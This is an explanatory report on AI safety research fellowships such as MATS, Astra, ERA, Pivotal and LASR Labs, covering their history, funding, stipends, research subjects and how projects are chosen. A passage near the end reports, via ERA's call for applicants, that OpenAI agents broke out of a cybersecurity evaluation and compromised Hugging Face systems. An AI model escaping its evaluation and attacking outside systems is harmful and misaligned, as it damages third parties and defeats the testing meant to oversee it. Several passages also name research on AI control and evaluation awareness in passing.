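# In-person AI safety research fellowships after 2023

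## What is a mentored research fellowship, and what existed before 2024?

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is technical. Researchers in interpretability try to work out what goes on inside a trained neural network, and researchers in evaluations test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems. The field also includes AI governance, which concerns the rules that governments and companies might adopt. The field was still small in spring 2024, when MATS, its largest mentored research programme, put the number of technical researchers at about 500.

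A mentored research fellowship is a funded, full-time programme of roughly two to six months that helps people starting a research career or changing careers enter AI safety. Each participant, called a fellow, carries out a research project under a named mentor. The mentor is an established researcher who usually keeps a job at a university, non-profit or AI company and gives each fellow a few hours a week. Programme staff handle selection and provide desks, housing and day-to-day help. Fellows who take part at the same time form a cohort. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which for years called its fellows "scholars", built this model in Berkeley, California.

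A newcomer can learn to train a neural network from a course, but it is harder to learn without a mentor how to choose a question worth three months of work, or how to notice after three weeks that it isn't. MATS calls this ability research taste. On the scale it gives its fellows, a middling score describes someone who can tell when they are stuck but cannot reliably find a better direction. Few of the fellows who joined in the winter of 2023–24 expected to get such guidance without a programme. When MATS asked what they would otherwise have done, 24% said they would have worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) without a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside the field. Eight people (13%) expected to do alignment research with a mentor.

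In the same cohort, 95% of mentors told MATS that one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. MATS regards mentor time as its limiting constraint and designs much of its program to save it.

### A fellow's path through MATS in winter 2023–24

That winter's cohort was the fifth since the programme began, as SERI MATS, in late 2021. The previous winter's cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page, and spent six weeks online and then two months in Berkeley.

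MATS chose its mentors first. It considered how much a prospective mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of that research, and what the person would do without the programme's support. It then divided a limited number of places among the chosen mentors, reasoning that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. MATS gives 20 mentors in its summary of the cohort but names 23, probably because it counted four mentors from one New York University research group, who shared a stream, as one.

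Applicants to MATS chose one or more streams, each a group of places tied to one mentor, organisation or subject, and each mentor judged the applications to their own stream. In its call for applications, MATS advised that one strong application might be worth more than moderate ones to several mentors, because the questions could be hard. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show their progress. Jessica Rumbelow asked what one could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone. For streams that needed programmers, MATS also bought a standard coding test, but it could afford the test for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. MATS accepted 15% of the 429 people who applied. Mentors' acceptance rates (places offered divided by applications received) ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

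Nanda added a remote training phase of about a month for 30 people, which ended with a research sprint in pairs. He chose ten of the 30 for Berkeley, based mainly on how they did in the sprint.

The 63 fellows worked for ten weeks, from 8 January to 15 March 2024. All but five spent at least part of that time in Berkeley, where MATS used Lighthaven, a former inn of six detached buildings, as both housing and office. Living where they worked suited most fellows, but the arrangement suited some mentors less well. One complained of having to meet fellows on a couch in a public area for lack of meeting rooms.

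Fellows received $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, from a separate organisation, AI Safety Support, while MATS covered the office and housing and reimbursed travel and computing costs. The hourly rate had been $40 the summer before. MATS cut it after surveying former fellows, 85% of whom said they would have accepted the lower rate, and estimated that the saving paid for about 18 more places. MATS acknowledged that the survey missed anyone whom a low stipend would have kept from applying, and it had heard of one such person. Funding came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), DALHAP Investments and individual donors, but it was not enough to give most mentors as many fellows as they asked for.

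Each fellow met their mentor at least once a week. Fellows reported that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and a mean of three, so a minority must have spent much more. One fellow said their mentor read their updates daily and helped write the paper. Another, who worked remotely, had 20 to 30 minutes a week with their mentor towards the end and did the project mostly alone. When asked about the most valuable part of the programme, 38% of fellows chose mentorship, and half of the others chose being around their peers.

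Between these meetings the fellow saw a research manager, a programme staff member who helps with planning, obstacles and career decisions so that the mentor does not have to. This role was new. MATS had previously offered coaching to any fellow who asked, but the coaches did not normally meet the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody was well placed to spot a problem they shared. In autumn 2023 MATS tried having a staff member hold a compulsory weekly check-in with each fellow of one mentor, Ethan Perez, ask about progress and obstacles, and send Perez a written summary. Perez thought the summaries supplied almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS extended the arrangement to most of the winter cohort.

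Mentors help decide whether a fellow may stay on after the main programme, so a fellow who is struggling has a reason to hide it from the person best able to help. A research manager also gives the fellow someone else to tell. It is hard to establish whether research management adds much to the research. The median fellow reported getting 10% more done because of it and valued it at $1,000; the median mentor also said 10%, and valued it at $3,000. These are retrospective estimates of a ten-week programme, with no comparison group. Another of the mentors' answers may be more informative, as 57% said they would probably not have found the time to do the research manager's work themselves. A reader of MATS's retrospective objected that fellows should write their own reports, since managing a mentor is a skill researchers need. Staff replied that ten weeks leave little time to teach it.

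Halfway through, every fellow submitted a research plan. It had to describe a way AI might cause harm, argue that the project would make that harm less likely, and include a schedule. Ten former fellows marked the plans, which fellows could also turn into grant applications. The programme ended with a two-day symposium, where each fellow gave a ten-minute talk to other fellows and Bay Area researchers, who graded it.

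Ten weeks is a short time to finish a paper, and many fellows wanted to continue. The extension gives selected fellows more months of funding and mentorship after the main programme. In 2024 it ran for about four months from 1 April. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement and generally also independent funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund (a fund that makes grants for reducing catastrophic risks). MATS treated the grantmaker's decision as an outside check on the research. It accepted 36 of the 50 applicants. More than half of the 36 moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, a few stayed in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely.

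The programme has kept this structure as it has grown. By 2026, applicants first chose broad tracks and, if they progressed, then chose individual streams. MATS also offered extensions of six to twelve months, and said it had recently accepted about 80% of those who applied for one. For the autumn 2026 cohort, again ten weeks long, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel.

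### How programmes of this kind differ

Other programmes can differ from MATS in several ways, starting with who sets the research question. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors most often shaped a project together with the fellow, but some assigned a topic or offered a list. Fellows who are given a question can start at once, while finding their own gives them more practice in the judgement that mentorship is supposed to teach but may take weeks of a short programme.

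Fellows can also work alone or in teams. At MATS, this depended on the stream. Nanda's fellows continued in the pairs they had formed during the sprint, and the New York University mentors put a small team on each project. LASR Labs, in London, places all its fellows in teams of three or four, and each team writes one paper.

A programme can run its own office, share a building with other safety organisations, or send fellows to the mentor's workplace, as MATS does with those who join the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group in Berkeley. Location matters mainly because it affects whom fellows meet. The median MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 left with five more professional contacts and five more possible collaborators, and MATS noted smaller gains among those who took part remotely. That comparison is weak evidence, because only five fellows were fully remote and "contact"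 was loosely defined.

A fellowship's mentors may work for a different organisation from the one that funds it. Charitable grants supported MATS even when the mentor worked for an AI company. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, ran its Astra Fellowship the same winter and adopted the same hourly rate. AI companies later started their own fellowships.

The last difference is who hires the fellows afterwards. MATS did not promise its fellows a job, and they went on to companies, non-profits, universities and independent work. Its mentors judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one, that 77% could produce a first-author paper at a leading conference, and that 16% could found a research organisation. The mentors made these forecasts about their own fellows halfway through the programme, and the figures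 don't measure how many fellows later did these things. The fellows were more cautious, and over 60% of them still counted a thin publication record among the obstacles to a career in the field when the programme ended.

### Remote programmes and bootcamps

Part-time remote programmes serve many of the same people, offering a research project without the full-time commitment or the shared office. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs participants with mentors for three months at 5 to 20 hours a week and requires no previous research experience. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, and SPAR called it the largest of any AI safety research "fellowship". SPAR is not a fellowship in the narrower sense used for MATS and its successors, because participants can fit it around study or a job and may never meet their mentor in person. AI Safety Camp, whose eleventh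 edition took place online from January to April 2026, forms teams around projects chosen in advance. Each team has a project lead, who proposes the question, picks the members and needs only some research experience. Members commit ten hours a week.

Bootcamps are full-time and in person, like fellowships, but they teach a curriculum. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings people to LISA for four to five weeks of machine learning engineering, with an optional first week reviewing neural networks. Its participants learn existing techniques, whereas fellows are expected to discover something new and have mentors because nobody knows the answer beforehand.

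In practice, the boundary between these fellowships and other programmes is not entirely sharp. MATS lets some fellows take part remotely and, in exceptional cases, part-time at 20 hours a week, and Nanda's remote training phase had much in common with a course. People also move between kinds of programme. ARENA had run three times by the middle of 2024, and its alumni already included MATS and LASR Labs fellows. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow.

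## Which programmes opened or grew after 2023, and why?

Four fellowships came to operate alongside MATS: the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, LASR Labs and Pivotal in London, and ERA in Cambridge. Astra is fairly close to a copy of MATS, but ERA and Pivotal descend from two groups that started in 2021, and LASR Labs grew out of research projects that a small organisation called AI Safety Hub ran for students. After 2023 these three programmes took new names, raised their pay and, in the case of ERA and Pivotal, gave up or split off subjects other than AI.

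### ERA and Pivotal

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) began in April 2021 as a University of Cambridge project to promote research on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Its main activity was a summer research fellowship. The fellowship split off in 2023 and became ERA, which said it changed its name partly because five groups had almost the same one. These included CERI itself, CHERI in Switzerland, and SERI at Stanford, whose initials were once part of MATS's name. Some of the similarity between these fellowships therefore comes from their shared background in groups concerned with existential risk.

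A new organisation, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), took over the fellowship from CERI, which became an ordinary student group. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows had been undergraduates. In summer 2023 ERA took about 30 fellows for eight weeks from more than 600 applicants. They worked on AI, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear weapons or miscellaneous topics. ERA paid each of them about £4,800, an annual rate of £31,200, and gave free accommodation to those who came to Cambridge. Each subject had a research manager who helped choose its fellows and met them every week. MATS did not try compulsory weekly meetings of this kind until that autumn, so ERA cannot have taken the idea from MATS.

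ERA then limited the fellowship to AI. When a reader asked why, ERA cited its partners in Cambridge, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and an AI safety laboratory in the engineering department, and the other AI safety groups in its office building. It gave more weight to what its alumni had done. Four of the six whose stories it had published were still doing AI safety projects, and ERA inferred that newcomers could have an impact sooner in AI than in established fields such as nuclear security or climate change. Six stories that ERA chose are weak evidence for this, but the inference is plausible because a young field has fewer senior people ahead of the junior ones.

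ERA lengthened its fellowship from eight weeks to ten during 2026, so published descriptions give different lengths. It advertised eight weeks for the winter cohort, from 2 February to 27 March. The summer cohort ran for ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September, according to *ERA*, a notice from C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre. ERA again set ten weeks for winter 2027, from 18 January to 26 March.

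ERA's fellows have changed too. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people: seven in technical AI safety, eight in technical AI governance (technical work that supports rules for AI, such as measuring computing power or verifying compliance) and nine in AI governance. Undergraduates still take part, but one fellow had spent a decade at Google and another had advised the office of Spain's prime minister. By autumn 2026, ERA claimed on its *Careers* page to have supported more than 200 researchers over six years, up from just over 60 by the end of summer 2023. It had grown from one fellowship a year in 2025 to at least five programmes a year. Biosecurity has returned in a fellowship on its overlap with AI, and there is also a residency in frontier AI security.

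Pivotal has a similar history. It began as CHERI, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In 2024 the group renamed itself Pivotal Research, because it no longer worked only in Switzerland, and moved its summer fellowship to the LISA office in London. It called that summer's fellowship its fourth. If CHERI had held one every summer, the first was in 2021, before MATS had any fellows. Of the two new co-directors, Tobias Häberli had run CHERI's programme and Tilman Räuker had been ERA's research manager for technical AI safety.

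Pivotal Research's 2024 fellowship lasted nine weeks, paid £5,000 and covered biosecurity as well as AI. From 2025 Pivotal held two fellowships a year. The fifth ran from February to April 2025 and the sixth that summer. Harvard career services advertised the seventh for 9 February to 10 April 2026, and the eighth ran from 29 June to 28 August 2026. When recruiting roughly 25 fellows for the eighth, Pivotal reported "seven cohorts and 129 alumni". In 2026 Räuker also announced a separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship.

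### LASR Labs

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) seems to go back to an Oxford student group that ran supervised research projects called "Labs". The group's founders described these projects in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* and gave a contact address at AI Safety Hub, which later ran a programme called AI Safety Hub Labs. In summer 2023, AI Safety Hub put participants into groups of three to five for twelve weeks, full-time or part-time, each under a more senior researcher. It had too little money to pay them. LASR Labs later reported that workshops or conferences had accepted papers from four of the five groups.

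The programme became LASR Labs in 2024. It still ran for twelve weeks with fellows in teams, but they now worked full-time from LISA. The round that began in February 2025 lasted thirteen weeks, with the first spent comparing possible projects, and paid £11,000. The stipend for the cohort starting on 11 January 2027 is £15,000, also for thirteen weeks.

The programme's aim changed along with its pay. AI Safety Hub originally aimed to help people start doing safety research, and its staff were pleasantly surprised by the quality of what the groups produced in twelve weeks. LASR Labs now promises a submitted paper and recruits people who want a job on a technical safety team within a year. It says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

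### Astra

Constellation, which gives office space to AI safety researchers from many organisations, announced a new programme called Astra in October 2023. Constellation offered about 20 places from 8 January to 1 April 2024, alongside a shorter visit for about 20 people who already did AI safety research. It had helped run training before, including a machine learning bootcamp and a month-long research programme with Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley.

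A reader commenting on the announcement asked how to choose between Astra and MATS, which would run in the same city at nearly the same time. One reply listed MATS's strengths but called Astra the obvious choice for anyone mainly interested in AI governance, because MATS had no governance mentors that winter. Astra was therefore filling a gap in governance mentoring as well as following an example.

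It then stopped for 21 months. In the meantime, *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, became well known. According to Constellation, it grew out of work by two fellows from the first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland and Dean went on to co-found the AI Futures Project. Constellation also says that over 80% of the cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

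Astra returned in January 2026. According to Ryan Kidd of MATS, former members of the MATS team had gone on to "(re)found" it, so the second Astra may owe more to MATS than the first did. The notice for that cohort, *Astra Fellowship*, offered three to six months. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page lists a main programme from 5 January to 31 March and an extension to the end of June, but also calls Astra a five-month fellowship. The next cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, with one stream for machine learning research and another for strategy and governance. *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Constellation's call for the second stream, allows fellows living in the UK to work from LISA.

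### What the others took from MATS, and what each offers now

MATS added more places than any of the other programmes. In summer 2026 it placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. That was nearly double its winter 2023–24 intake and more than twice the combined intake of ERA and Pivotal that summer. In autumn 2026 MATS ran its first autumn cohort, going from two fellowships a year to three, and opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

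The older programmes moved towards MATS's methods. Pivotal used to accept people based on a research proposal and find them a mentor afterwards. In 2025 Häberli and Räuker announced a "mentor-first" model in *Applications Open*, in which Pivotal presents its mentors before it selects fellows, much as MATS does. ERA still accepts fellows first and matches them with mentors later. Both now offer extensions: up to six months at Pivotal, and six months or more at ERA for its best fellows.

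The table gives the terms of each programme's latest or next cohort as of late 2026. A date in brackets means the figure is from another cohort, and a dash means the figure is missing.

| Programme and cohort | Length | Fellows | Stipend | Compute budget | Cohorts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 weeks (10 in autumn 2026) | About 120 (summer 2026) | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $8,000 on others | 3 from 2026 |
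| Astra, September 2026 to February 2027 | 5 months | About 20 (2024) | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month for empirical research (January 2026) | 2 in 2026 |
| LASR Labs, 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 weeks | Teams of 3–4; five teams (2023) | £15,000 in all | — | 1 in 2024 |
| ERA, 18 January to 26 March 2027 | 10 weeks (8 in winter 2026) | 24 (summer 2026) | £10,000 in all | — | 2 in 2026 |
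| Pivotal, 29 June to 28 August 2026 | 9 weeks | About 25 | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | £2,500 or more (February 2026) | 2 from 2025 |

Among the British programmes, ERA pays £1,000 a week, up from £600 in 2023. Pivotal pays about £670 or £890, up from about £560 in 2024. LASR Labs pays about £1,150, and AI Safety Hub paid nothing. For winter 2027, MATS pays a third more than it did three years earlier.

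Housing accounts for some of the differences in stipends. MATS provides it on top of the stipend. Constellation did the same for the first Astra cohort, but its 2026 benefits list doesn't include housing, so fellows probably spend part of Astra's higher monthly stipend on rent in Berkeley. ERA housed its 2023 fellows in Cambridge for free, whereas its *About the Fellowship* now lists meals, travel and visa support alongside the £10,000, but not housing. Pivotal offers up to £2,000 towards housing for fellows from outside London, according to Pivotal Research.

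Several other programmes bring researchers together in person. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a fellowship of about three months at its London office. HeySuccess' *GovAI* listing says the next winter cohort runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027, with a salary of about £12,000. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory has a summer fellowship for undergraduates and graduate students to pursue their own projects on AI and other existential risks. LASR Labs names PIBBSS, which started from the study of intelligent behaviour in living and social systems, among the programmes most like itself. AI companies have also started fellowships, most prominently the Anthropic Fellows Program.

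### Grants and applicants

Nearly all of this growth relied on one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It backed CERI's fellowship in March 2022 and then gave ERA £661,720 (about $822,620), a figure it last revised in April 2025. The ERA grant probably dates from January 2023, because the record of ERA's next grant mentions earlier support from that month.

Open Philanthropy lists ERA's next grant, which paid for the summer fellowship once it dealt only with AI, as both £809,000 and $832,814. These amounts are inconsistent, since £809,000 would have been about $1 million at the exchange rate of ERA's earlier grant. Someone may have revised one figure and not the other, so the grant was worth somewhere between $0.8 million and $1 million.

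The other two London programmes received less. Open Philanthropy gave CHERI two grants totalling $286,500, and a further 354,860 Swiss francs (about $395,600) for its first summer as Pivotal Research (*Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024*). It gave AI Safety Hub £37,359 to match students with mentors, and gave the same programme about six times as much, £230,010 (about $288,700), under the name LASR Labs.

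The clearest sign that money mattered is at LASR Labs, which could not pay anyone in summer 2023 but paid each fellow £11,000 in early 2025. The other programmes already paid stipends, and their grants seem to have funded more places and longer stays. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a Coefficient Giving staff member, also lists MATS and Constellation as grantees. All five programmes therefore depended partly on the judgement of the same few people, so their simultaneous growth is weaker evidence of success than it would be if five funders had reached the same view separately.

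Applications grew much faster than the number of places. MATS reports in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* that it had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers for summer 2026. Its applications had grown about fivefold since winter 2023–24, while its places had doubled. ERA was already receiving about 20 applications for every place in 2023, and Pivotal says it usually accepts around 3% of applicants.

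A large number of applicants does not prove that they would do good research, but MATS has some evidence of quality because its mentors rank the applicants they would be willing to take. In summer 2026, 189 applicants were ranked by at least one stream, and the 63 of them who received no offer went on a waiting list. MATS could therefore have taken 50% more fellows without going below its mentors' standards, provided the mentors had the time. The 63 are a low estimate of the suitable applicants it turned away, since only 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the mentors.

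Events in AI have given the programmes another reason to expand. In its call for winter 2027, ERA described how OpenAI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argued that the next two to three years could be critical and that only a handful of mentors and organisations were working on the problem. The incident happened too late to explain ERA's growth earlier in 2026, but the call shows how ERA now justifies its work to applicants.

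### Hazell's case for funding talent programmes

Julian Hazell, who joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance team in August 2023, argued for funding such programmes in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (Hazell, 2025). According to Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell* page, he had led the funder's inquiries into grants for training AI safety researchers, among other subjects. The grants to ERA, LASR Labs and Pivotal came under a different heading, building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, so his argument is one grantmaker's view of the field and not the official rationale for those awards. He published it on 28 August 2025, the day Astra reopened for applications, when the British programmes had been receiving grants for two years or more.

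According to Hazell, organisations compete fiercely for the few people who can work on hard safety problems, and when they asked him for names he often had fewer than he would have liked. Yet many clever people try to enter the field and fail, at least at first. His explanation was that employers want someone who can contribute at once, while newcomers lack training, contacts and knowledge of the subject. A three-month fellowship can supply much of that. Hazell credited his own start largely to such a programme, a summer fellowship at GovAI.

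Hazell also preferred to invest in people because they can change direction when priorities do. In 2020 and 2021 his colleague Luke Muehlhauser had written that work on AI governance lacked clarity about which intermediate goals to pursue. Hazell thought the position had improved but was still very uncertain. He expected a multiplier effect as well, because people who go through a programme often later train others or run programmes themselves. Räuker, for example, moved from managing research at ERA to directing Pivotal.

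Hazell gave no figures when he argued that a fellow's salary for three months "just isn't that expensive", and salary is the smaller part of the cost. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow in 2026 at $40,800, whereas the stipend for a ten-week cohort that year was about $11,500. The rest goes on housing, computing, staff and the like. The $40,800 leaves out the mentors' hours, which MATS regards as its main constraint. Applicants also spend time on their applications. ERA expects its first form to take about two hours, and Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour after concluding that the time was a real burden for many applicants. None of this makes the programmes expensive if they change careers, but Hazell's post does not estimate the cost per career changed, which his argument needed.

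*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also begins from the multiplier, but offers somewhat more support for it, drawing on survey work by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team and conversations with people who work on AI risk. According to the essay, these suggest that earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on people now in the field. A known weakness of such evidence is that people in the field can describe what helped them, but their accounts reveal little about the fellows who left or about those who would have entered the field without help.

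Hazell closed by asking donors with $250,000 or more to contact him and urging people with experience in AI safety to start new programmes or add one to an existing organisation. He noted that some of the most successful programmes had begun as experiments by one or two people. Räuker, who took part in the first ARENA bootcamp and organised Pivotal's first fellowship, has argued in *tilmanr's shortform* that new programmes attract people who trust the community and enjoy risk, and that these traits might be loosely correlated with later success. He presented this as a hunch from experience and invited someone to test it on data from several fellowships. He also counted the expansion of existing programmes as part of the field's growth.

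Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made the sharpest criticism under Hazell's post. She asked what the talent was for. Training people for government seemed good to her, but recruiting for Anthropic seemed bad. If enough fellows joined AI companies, she said, the return on the money might be negative. Hazell replied that participants can take a variety of roles outside government and the AI companies. That is true, but it does not answer her objection about those who do join the companies.

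Michael Dickens, another commenter, tried to quantify Elmore's worry. He cited figures showing that 80% of MATS alumni were working on AI safety and 10% on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. He thought 10% was too high but that the overall return was still positive. He was less sure about the 27% who worked at AI companies, since he was uneasy even about safety work done there. His conclusion holds only if an alumnus in capabilities does less than eight times as much harm as one in safety does good, and people who disagree about AI companies will disagree about that ratio. It also depends on what the alumni would have done without MATS, since the programme deserves neither credit nor blame for careers it didn't change.

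Dickens had questioned in an earlier post whether the Horizon Institute was effective, and he asked Hazell about this. Horizon places people with technical knowledge in US policy jobs, and Hazell had recommended it to smaller donors. Another commenter, Levin, who had also recommended donations to Horizon, replied, speaking only for himself. He thought fellows' publications were a poor measure of nearly any talent programme. He preferred to look at where fellows work shortly afterwards, and he rated Horizon as strong on that measure. He also relied on his own judgement of how good the fellows are. He had spent time on that judgement and it was favourable, but he could share little of the evidence behind it and conceded that this was not a very satisfying answer.

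Dickens accepted that the fellows were talented and that Horizon got them into important positions, but he doubted that they would use those positions to reduce existential risk. He thought their public writing was better evidence on that question than their job placements. Placement figures cannot settle his doubt, because they count a fellow who gets a relevant job and then works on something else as a success. But public writing is also incomplete evidence, since officials often do their most useful work in documents that only their office reads.

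## What do fellows work on, and who chooses the question?

In winter 2023–24 an applicant could choose between MATS and Astra largely by subject. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Constellation's announcement, recommended Astra for AI governance and named three other interests that it served better. Astra's governance mentors were Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo and staff from two other organisations. Astra also had three mentors from Open Philanthropy for "worldview investigations", Open Philanthropy's name for research on large uncertain questions that affect what a funder should support, while MATS had none. Only Astra worked with ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a group that tests what AI models can do on their own. Applicants interested in AI ethics could work at Astra with the philosopher Rob Long.

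Kidd had no reason to flatter a competitor, so his list is probably fair. But it reflects who had agreed to mentor that winter more than any settled policy. Astra had only one AI ethics mentor, Long, and would not have covered the subject if Long had been busy. Another person who answered the same applicant thought the programmes differed mainly in their advisers and location.

### How the subjects moved

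MATS has since filled most of these gaps. In autumn 2026 it offered seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Topics can vary widely within a track. The strategy and forecasting track includes one stream on nuclear threats, influence operations and "moral game theory", and another on AI tools for safety researchers and better coordination among funders. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, now supplies mentors to MATS.

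The match on AI ethics is weaker. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists Rosie Campbell of Eleos, a non-profit led by Long that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. But her stream is in the founding and field-building track, for people launching organisations and programmes, and Kidd was probably thinking of applicants who wanted to do the philosophy.

Astra has kept the governance work that set it apart. Nine of the 24 mentors on its January 2026 list work at the policy organisations RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Safe AI Forum. For the cohort that began in September 2026, mentors in the strategy and governance stream include people from Constellation's funder Coefficient Giving, the AI Policy Network and Forethought, which researches how to handle a rapid transition to advanced AI.

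Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists alignment, evaluations, AI control and scalable oversight as subjects for machine learning research. AI control means preventing a system from doing harm even if it is trying to, and scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Earlier Astra fellows published an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model.

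ERA divides its fellows among technical AI safety, technical AI governance and AI governance. In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, her call for winter 2027, Reuben (2026) argued that the field had put little effort into developing researchers who can work across technical and policy questions. Technical AI governance is the obvious track for such researchers. It has 18 of the 50 names in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and the summer list combined, and the other two tracks have 16 each.

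In summer 2026, one technical fellow looked for signs in a model's internal states that it had detected that it was being tested. In technical governance, another studied whether a newer training method makes it cheaper to train a model on scattered computers, which matters for verifying limits on computing power. A former prosecutor in the governance track studied corporate criminal liability for dangerous AI development. The track labels are loose, however. ERA also put a project on British labour policy under technical governance, so the count of 18 probably overstates how many fellows did technical work in support of rules.

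LASR Labs has stayed technical. It requires every project to aim at reducing existential risk and to address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific account of how an AI system could cause harm. In winter 2026, its research subjects included interpretability, evaluation awareness (whether models can tell that someone is testing them) and chain-of-thought faithfulness (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer). Some fellows worked on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study it.

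Biosecurity's place in these fellowships has changed more than any other subject's. ERA dropped biosecurity when it limited its main fellowship to AI, then launched a separate programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme on biological threats that AI could make worse, open to applicants from biology, public health and policy as well as machine learning. By summer 2026 the programme ran for ten weeks, according to *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, a listing from the engineering biology consortium EBRC.

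Pivotal Research advertised biosecurity alongside AI for its early 2025 cohort. From that summer, its call for applications narrowed biosecurity to the overlap between AI and biology, listed with technical safety, governance and policy, and technical governance. In 2026, its Frontier Biodefense Fellowship again covered biosecurity more broadly, with projects on protective equipment, pathogen detection and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

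MATS added its first biosecurity track in autumn 2026, saying that biological AI models and chatbots useful in the laboratory were shortening the time before dangerous capabilities arrived. It wants projects with a realistic chance of changing outcomes within 6 to 12 months, which is ambitious for work that starts with a ten-week fellowship.

On paper, four of the five programmes would now consider both a machine learning engineer and a lawyer. ERA and Pivotal started with all existential risks and narrowed their scope, while MATS started with alignment and widened. The programmes still differ in their balance of technical and policy work. About two-thirds of ERA's 2026 fellows were in its two governance tracks, while LASR Labs takes nobody for policy work. Their technical safety work overlaps closely. For example, Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests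 advanced models, mentored at LASR Labs in winter 2026 and worked with an ERA fellow that summer. An applicant interested in control or evaluations could find a suitable project at any of the five, and would learn more from the mentor lists than from the programmes' descriptions of themselves.

### Who proposes the project

Two programmes with the same subjects can give fellows quite different work, depending on where the research question comes from. At Pivotal, it now comes mostly from the mentor. Häberli and Räuker introduced this mentor-first model in 2025, reasoning that projects would be well scoped from the start because mentors had already thought about which contributions would be most valuable. Astra's empirical fellows hear pitches from their host organisation in the first days and settle on a project with their mentor. In Astra's strategy and governance stream, most fellows work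 on their mentor's research priorities.

A mentor's question is more likely to lead to a result that somebody will use, but the fellow gets less practice in research taste. If most projects come from mentors, fellows mostly test ideas that established researchers already find plausible, and an applicant who thinks those researchers are looking in the wrong place has to find a mentor who will tolerate the disagreement.

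Constellation expects a small number of Astra fellows to do independent strategy research. It lists subjects it would like to see, such as preventing a concentration of power or putting AI strategy into practice in governments and companies, and says the bar for these fellows is high. A high bar is sensible in a five-month programme, but it means that the fellows who work independently are mainly those who can already pick a good question.

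At MATS, who chooses the question still depends on the mentor. According to the MATS page for Byron Cohen, a winter 2026 mentor, Cohen welcomes ideas from fellows that Cohen has not thought of and lets them spend the first week trying several projects before choosing one. The empirical track is less open-ended, because MATS wants each project scoped to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper, a set of evaluations or a piece of software.

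ERA gives its fellows the most say. It finds mentors only after making its offers, so its staff can work with each cohort on the fellows' own ideas. ERA quotes Carson Ezell, a 2024 fellow, on how much freedom he had to explore his own ideas. The approach suits people who arrive knowing something that AI safety researchers don't, such as the former prosecutor. It has also produced work that few machine learning mentors would have proposed. One example, listed in ERA's *Research projects*, is a 2023 report on what role the United Nations might play in governing AI models, which Claire Dennis wrote with collaborators from the Simon Institute and the UN University.

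The drawback is that ERA accepts fellows before anyone has promised to supervise their ideas. Any scoping that ERA and the fellow haven't finished beforehand has to be done during the ten weeks, and the eventual mentor may care less about the fellow's project than about their own. ERA also relies on essays and interviews to pick fellows. Pivotal can set a work task designed by the applicant's prospective mentor, which is probably a better test of whether the two can work together.

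LASR Labs assigns fellows to projects after admission, from a list that others have drawn up. Fellows spend the first week, called week 0, reading and criticising a handful of proposed projects. They state their preferences at the end of the week, and staff match them into teams for the remaining twelve weeks. LASR Labs says that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years, so a week can only be an introduction.

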